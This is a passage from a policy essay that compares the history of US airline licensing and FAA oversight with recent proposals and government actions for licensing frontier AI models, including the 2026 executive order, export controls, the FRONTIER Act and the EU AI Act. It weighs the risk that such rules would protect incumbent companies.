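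According to Time, an FAA manager, John Tutora, said that three months before the crash he had called for a review of ValuJet's authority to fly, and that his report was ignored. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that inspectors had found reasons for concern as early as 1994. Yet straight after the crash, the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, and the head of the FAA, David Hinson, declared ValuJet safe. The FAA grounded the airline five weeks later.

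Inspectors said they were overworked and short of staff, which might explain much of this without any favouritism. But the FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it, and its parent department had recently estimated that new airlines were saving passengers $4 billion a year, so officials had reason to want ValuJet to succeed. According to Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592*, Hinson later conceded that officials should have dealt sooner with the problems of the airline's "extraordinarily rapid growth". If the FAA was too close to the industry here, this benefited a newcomer that was taking passengers from the established airlines.

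In 1996 Congress changed the FAA's mandate so that the agency no longer had to balance promoting the industry against safety. According to the GAO, the FAA also set up a national team to help review new airlines during certification and their first year of flying. The added review made starting an airline somewhat harder, but neither Congress nor the FAA limited the number of new airlines. ValuJet resumed flying in September 1996 and took the name AirTran the following year.

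### The Boeing 737 MAX

With the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA was too close to an established company. Two of these jets crashed within five months, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had designed the software to rely on one sensor at a time.

The FAA lets employees of aircraft makers do much of the certification work on its behalf, because it lacks the staff and often the expertise to do it all. A House committee concluded in 2020 that this had left the FAA with far too little control over Boeing, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nothing changed, but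 it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The FAA's closeness to Boeing does not explain everything, since Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the aircraft's software.

An aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval for each design, which is a different licence from an airline's safety certificate. This licence also raises the question of whether a friendly regulator would protect an established company from newcomers. The rules helped Boeing in one way, by letting it get the 737 MAX approved as a change to the original 737 of 1967. Parts of the aircraft therefore had to meet only older standards, while a company with an entirely new design would have had to meet the current ones.

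The FAA still approved competing aircraft. In 2016 it certified the C Series, a jet from the Canadian company Bombardier that competed with the smallest 737s. The following year, Boeing tried to keep the jet out of the American market by complaining to the trade authorities that Bombardier was selling it below cost with government subsidies. The Commerce Department proposed duties of nearly 300 percent, but the US International Trade Commission rejected Boeing's case in January 2018.

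## Whether a frontier AI licensing body would protect incumbents

The FAA licenses airlines for safety and does not consider whether the country needs another one. Since 2023 politicians, researchers and some AI companies have proposed similar licensing for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Critics argue that the licensing body would come to protect the companies it had already approved, as the Board did. By late 2026 Congress had not created such a body, but the US government had begun to influence which models companies released and when.

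### Proposals since 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, discussed licences as one option in *Frontier AI Regulation*. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to issue licences. Congress did not act on the idea.

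Governments mostly asked AI developers for information instead of requiring licenses. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but OpenAI opposed it and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 California passed a milder law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York passed a similar one.

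Altman also changed his position. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

The policy researcher Dean Ball sought alternatives to government licensing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that private bodies, overseen by government, should certify developers that volunteered. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Later that year, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

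A voluntary certificate could still favour established companies. A newcomer that could not afford one would face lawsuits that its certified competitors did not, and investors would take that risk into account. The size of the advantage would depend largely on the price of certification and how often people sued.

### The June 2026 order and the export controls

The American government became less wary of licensing in April 2026, when Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directing officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered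 frontier model".

Under the order, developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The order set no limit on how long the public might wait for the model after the partners received it. It expressly did not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

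Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter contained no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that people could get the same results from other public models. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government had not published the directive, so outsiders could not check either side's case.

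Both models were back on July 1. On June 26, OpenAI had released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The government agreed to a broad launch twelve days later. Adam Conner of the left-of-centre Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion.

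They are probably right about the largest developers. After what happened to Anthropic, a company would be reckless to release a powerful new model against the government's wishes. But the evidence comes from two established companies in one summer, so it does not show how officials would treat a small developer with its first frontier model.

The government finished its voluntary framework at the start of August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had previewed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covered, who had seen it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release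 Information on AI Testing Framework* then reported that the White House's cyber office had declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

In one respect, a developer in this position has less protection than an airline the Board rejected. World Airways could read the law it had to satisfy, get a written refusal and persuade a court that the Board had misread the statute. The June order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer could still challenge an export control under other laws, but it might struggle to prove that officials had misapplied a framework it had never seen. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes this as a broader habit of governing by executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

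### The FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would replace some of this discretion with law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not make developers get approval before a release. It would put more duties on them as they grew:

| Developer | Who is included | Main duties |
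|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish a safety framework, register and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a government-licensed auditor to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

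The Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which broadly means a threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding of danger. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

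Congress had not voted on any of this by early autumn. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The European Union's AI Act lets developers release a general-purpose model without prior approval, but requires those with the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

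### The Board's features in the new rules

The table compares these rules with eight features of the Board's regime. The American column covers the published order and what officials are known to have done, so the unpublished framework could change some entries.

| Feature | US order and export controls | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity test | Absent | Absent | Absent |
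| Cap on numbers | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Grandfathering | Undecided | Absent, though existing developers get longer to comply | Present until August 2027 for older models |
| Incumbents' right to object | Undecided; no formal right | Absent | Absent, though companies that build on a model can report breaches |
| Duty to promote the industry | Present | Undecided | Present, with special attention to small firms |
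| Price control | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Open-ended delay | Undecided; export controls had no published end date | Absent, though the Secretary could renew orders | Absent; developers need no approval before release |
| Rescue of failing firms | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The most important difference is in the first row. The Board could reject a competent airline because it thought passengers already had enough flights, whereas none of these rules lets officials reject a safe model on similar grounds. The absence of a cap is less reassuring, because the 1938 Act had none either.

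The FRONTIER Act contains wording that could become something like a necessity test. Its auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a new model could save businesses $10 billion a year, but existing models already save them $9.5 billion. An auditor who counted the full $10 billion could accept a fair amount of risk, but one who counted only the extra $500 million would find the model much harder to justify, because competitors got there first. The bill would apply this test only to very large developers, so most newcomers would not face it, but Congress could easily copy the wording into a broader law.

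Grandfathering is milder for AI developers than it was for airlines in 1938. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have a year from the law's passage to publish its safety framework. One that first reached the threshold several years later would have only 90 days. In Europe, developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. These head starts last months or a couple of years, whereas an airline that qualified in 1938 received a certificate with no expiry date.

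The right to object is harder to classify. The June order gives competitors no formal role, but *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a paper for the think tank Third Way, reports that officials acted against Anthropic after another company found the jailbreak and told them about it. The Wall Street Journal identified Amazon's chief executive as the source. Amazon makes its own AI models but is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it is a poor example of a company trying to damage a rival. Companies should be able to warn the government about dangerous products, including those of competitors. But the Board at least heard competitors' objections in public, where the applicant could answer them.

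The June order also commits the government to promoting AI innovation. Congress once gave the Board and the FAA similar duties for aviation. The FRONTIER Act would put its regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business, but would not itself tell the regulator to promote AI companies. Promotion helped the trunks under the Board and seems to have helped a newcomer at the FAA, so such a duty does not always favour incumbents. It still gives officials a reason to be lenient with whichever companies they think the country needs.

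The choice of trusted partners resembles the Board's route awards more closely than anything in the table. Suppose ten security companies want early access to a model that finds software flaws, and the government approves three. Those three can, perhaps for several weeks, offer customers something the other seven cannot, and the seven may never learn why they were rejected. This could close the market for products built on AI even if it did not limit the number of developers.

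### Refusal and cost

A regulator can keep companies out by refusing them permission, as the Civil Aeronautics Board mainly did, or by making permission too expensive, as modern airline licensing mainly does. Some applicants today pass the fitness test but never raise the money to start flying.

The order against Anthropic was a withdrawal of permission, since the company could do nothing immediately to get its models back. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work the same way for a limited time. Most other duties in the bill and the AI Act would exclude companies only if compliance cost them too much.

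Suppose complying with a licensing law costs every developer $20 million a year. A developer with an annual budget of $1 billion would spend 2 percent of it on compliance. One with a budget of $50 million would spend 40 percent and would probably give up or sell itself to a larger company, so the law would have removed a competitor even though nobody had denied it a license.

Size thresholds change this considerably. If the $20 million paid for the duties of a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, the smaller company would pay none of it, because its spending of $150 million over three years would be far below the $1 billion threshold. A company just reaching that threshold would be spending an average of $333 million a year, so the duties would take 6 percent of its budget. If the duties began only at the very large tier, they would take 0.6 percent of the budget of a company just reaching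 that tier.

| Annual AI budget | $20 million as a share of it | Tier under the FRONTIER Act, if revenue is high enough |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | Below the large tier |
| $333 million | 6% | Start of the large tier |
| $1 billion | 2% | Large |
| $3.33 billion | 0.6% | Start of the very large tier |

Thresholds also have drawbacks. A developer close to one might hold back its spending to stay below it. The bill also adds together the revenue and spending of companies under common control, so a small developer that joined a much larger company would take on that company's duties, which at least makes selling to one a little less attractive.

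The harder problem is that a small company could build a dangerous model. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, which used computing power and training cost to determine which models it covered. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could spend $3 billion in three years and still avoid the audit if it earned only $40 million in revenue. That would help a newcomer with few customers, but it would also exempt a very well-funded laboratory from the outside checks its competitors faced. The laboratory would still have to report on its new models, and the Secretary could still suspend them.

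In Europe, the maximum fine is 3 percent of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so small companies can be fined a larger share of their revenue. A developer with €10 billion in revenue faces a maximum of €300 million, while one with €50 million faces a maximum of €15 million, or 30 percent of its revenue. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it might never impose anything close to 30 percent, but a lender would have to consider the possibility.

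Unclear rules add to the expense. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that developers must report "serious incidents" involving their models, but that the Act defines the term only for AI systems, the finished products that contain models. A company with a large legal department can work out a cautious answer, but one with fifteen employees may have to guess or pay outside lawyers.

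Delay also hurts newcomers more than incumbents, even if officials treat everyone alike. While Fable and Mythos were unavailable, Anthropic could keep selling its older models, much as TWA kept its other routes while it waited for Denver. A company with only one model would have had nothing to sell for nearly three weeks.

### The arguments over who would benefit

Critics of licensing doubt that a regulator could remain independent of companies that know much more than it does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, has a budget of $15 million, according to Sexton. A developer at the bottom of the very large tier would spend more than 200 times as much on AI each year. CAISI must therefore depend on developers for much of what it knows about new models, as FAA inspectors depended on Boeing's engineers.

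The leading developers also help write the rules. According to a June commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI offered a complete plan for federal regulation while Washington was looking for one. OpenAI wanted Congress to turn recent state laws into a national standard, stop states from adding their own rules and strengthen CAISI. In 1938, by Levine's account, the airlines' trade association provided a lawyer to draft the bill that protected the airlines.

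OpenAI's proposal may not hurt its competitors. A small developer would find one national rulebook easier to follow than several state ones, and a stronger CAISI would depend less on the companies. But a company writing a plan for its own regulation is unlikely to include much that would hurt it.

In 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, accused large technology companies of spreading fear about AI so that regulation would weaken open-source competitors. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other campaign groups warned in an open letter to the President that a framework shared only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, and several supported regulating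 AI. They objected to the secrecy, which gave some companies a chance to prepare that others did not get.

This complaint is well founded, although no one knows how much the secrecy has helped the large companies. Developers that have seen the framework can plan their tests and release dates around it, while others might learn what it requires only after spending their money on training. No small developer is known to have abandoned a model for this reason, but the framework was only a few months old.

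Supporters of licensing reply that the danger justifies some loss of competition. The Board largely protected airlines from losing customers to one another, whereas a safety licence for AI would protect people outside the industry. If a badly run low-fare airline had gone out of business, its passengers would have lost their ticket money, but a badly protected AI model might help somebody make a biological weapon and kill people who had never used the model. It could therefore be reasonable to refuse an AI developer a licence in circumstances where refusing an airline a route would have been indefensible.

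This is the supporters' best argument, and it answers the airline comparison fairly well as long as the regulator is judging danger. It does not justify the kind of test that kept World Airways out. It also leaves open how much risk a regulator should accept. Officials who expect more blame for one disaster than for blocking ten useful models will tend to refuse too often. The Board faced a similar imbalance when it weighed the risk of an airline's collapse.

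Supporters also argue that few companies could reach the frontier even if no licence were required. Conner names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders, with a handful of other large companies behind them. A $20 million compliance bill is a smaller obstacle than the billions of dollars a company must raise for computing power.

That may be true today, but computing costs fall and developers find cheaper methods. Chinese companies already offer cheaper models that are close to the frontier, according to War on the Rocks, a national security website. Many of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Board's rules did limited harm while air traffic was small and airlines were losing money. They did far more once traffic had multiplied and the Board still would not admit a new trunk airline. The harm from a barrier to entry can therefore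 grow long after the barrier is created.

War on the Rocks also argues that unpredictable government action is worse for American companies than a proper regulator would be, because customers may turn to Chinese models when an American one suddenly disappears. It supports the kind of body that the June order was written to avoid. Anthropic took a similar position in its June statement, supporting a power to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. Critics could fairly note that Anthropic is large enough to afford compliance with such a system. But it made the argument after losing access to its own best products, which is a good reason to want clear rules even for a company with no wish to exclude competitors.

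### What policy experts worried about

In the best-known study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts what capture of American AI policy would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts mainly feared, more than barriers to entry, that industry influence would leave the country with no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

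Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials think about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, the industry's influence over academic research in 10, and its control of information in 9. The status of people in the industry, a version of the flattery that Levine's anonymous regulator had described, came up in 7.

Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and the experts gave opinions rather than measurements of lobbying's effects, before the events of 2026. But the AI companies' behaviour fits the experts' concern at least as well as it fits the airlines' history. The airlines asked Congress for an economic licence and got one, while OpenAI endorsed licensing in 2023 but had turned against it by 2025. If AI companies have captured policy, they seem to have done it more by delaying regulation than by obtaining a certificate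 that keeps others out.

The two kinds of capture can follow each other. A company might oppose any licence for years and then, once Congress was clearly going to pass one, support a version that it could meet easily and its competitors could not. "Skewed" rules, which worried several of the experts, could create that advantage without obvious favouritism. For example, a law that emphasised securing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, might suit companies that sell access over the internet but would be much harder on those that publish their weights for anyone to use.

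The action against Anthropic does not fit either account of capture neatly. Officials restricted an established developer, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considered similar in ability, stayed on the market. Sexton asked whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Department of War. The evidence does not settle that question, but it shows that an official with broad discretion could shift business from one incumbent to another, as the Board did when it chose among the trunk airlines.

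### Safeguards and the airline record

If Congress did create a licence, it could set deadlines to try to avoid the Board's delays. The Board's applicants waited for years under a law that required only that it act quickly. A deadline needs a fixed number of days and a consequence if the agency misses it. President Ford's bill would have granted the certificate automatically, while the 1978 Act let the hearing judge's decision take effect.

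Automatic approval is riskier for an AI model, because an overworked regulator might let through something dangerous that it had never tested. Automatic refusal would let the regulator block a company by doing nothing, as the Board did during its route moratorium. The 1978 solution is better than both. Under that approach, technical staff could publish an initial finding by a set date, and it would stand unless senior officials overruled it in time. This would work only if the staff had enough money to run the tests. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI, and the FAA's backlog shows that a safety regulator can fall behind.

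Published criteria would help less than people often assume, because the Board's criteria were public but broad enough to justify admitting almost any applicant or none. The FAA's rules are more useful because an airline can check its manuals and training against them and add what is missing. An AI developer would need similarly specific criteria, such as a limit on how much help a model may give with a dangerous task after experts have spent a set number of hours trying to get around its safeguards.

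Officials would have to keep some tests secret so that developers could not train a model merely to pass them. The coalition that wrote to the President accepted this, but wanted the standards, structure and procedures made public. The regulator could also show each developer its own results.

Developers must also be able to meet the criteria. Anthropic argued that no developer could prevent every jailbreak and that, if the government treated each one as grounds for a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. If Anthropic is right, every developer would violate a rule against all jailbreaks, and officials could choose which to punish. North American Airlines had made a similar complaint about the Board.

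The airline record most strongly supports banning a necessity test, since many new airlines appeared once Congress removed it. An AI law could bar the regulator from considering how many developers already exist, whether their models are good enough, or how much revenue they would lose. It could also require auditors to count a model's full benefits, which would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act's wording.

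Kahn and Robson's warning about strict financial tests suggests that a ban would not remove every way to protect incumbents. The equivalent for AI might be a rule that developers must hold enough insurance or cash to pay for a disaster. There is a good case for such a rule, since victims might otherwise get nothing. But if every developer had to hold the same amount, only the richest could do so, so the amount would need to vary with the danger of each model.

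As another safeguard, a competition authority could review the rules and major decisions. Airline history suggests advice alone would not achieve much. The Justice Department objected in vain to the airlines' joint flight cuts and to the Northwest and TWA mergers, but had more success when it supported Continental in court. A competition authority for AI should therefore be able to appeal, or at least to force the regulator to answer its objections in writing.

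The FRONTIER Act gives more attention to competition among auditors than among developers. It would have the GAO report every year on the market for licensed auditors and on whether they were independent of the industry. Their independence is a sensible concern because each very large developer would pay the auditor that judged it, and Sexton fears that the auditors could become rubber stamps. A growing company might also struggle to hire an auditor if the government licensed only two or three and the biggest developers kept them busy.

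Expiry dates worked well for the Board's own powers, which ended on schedule, but earlier temporary measures had a worse record. The Board first let airlines jointly cut flights as an exception, and within two years it was considering more such cuts. The Secretary of Commerce could likewise keep renewing a 90-day order against an AI model, although each renewal would need a new written finding and the developer could challenge it in court.

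Expiry dates are also less useful for open-weight models. Officials who suspend an online service can restore it if they later decide it is safe, but if they allow a developer to publish a model's weights and then change their minds, people will already have copies. A cautious regulator would therefore have reason to keep renewing its restrictions on open-weight models, and many challengers to the leading American companies publish their weights.

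Congress could write the licensing law to expire unless renewed. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Trahan's office mentions no expiry date. Congress renewed the Board's powers almost unchanged in 1958, so a renewal vote would be more useful if the regulator first had to publish how many newcomers had applied, how long each had waited, how many had given up, and what had happened to the rest.
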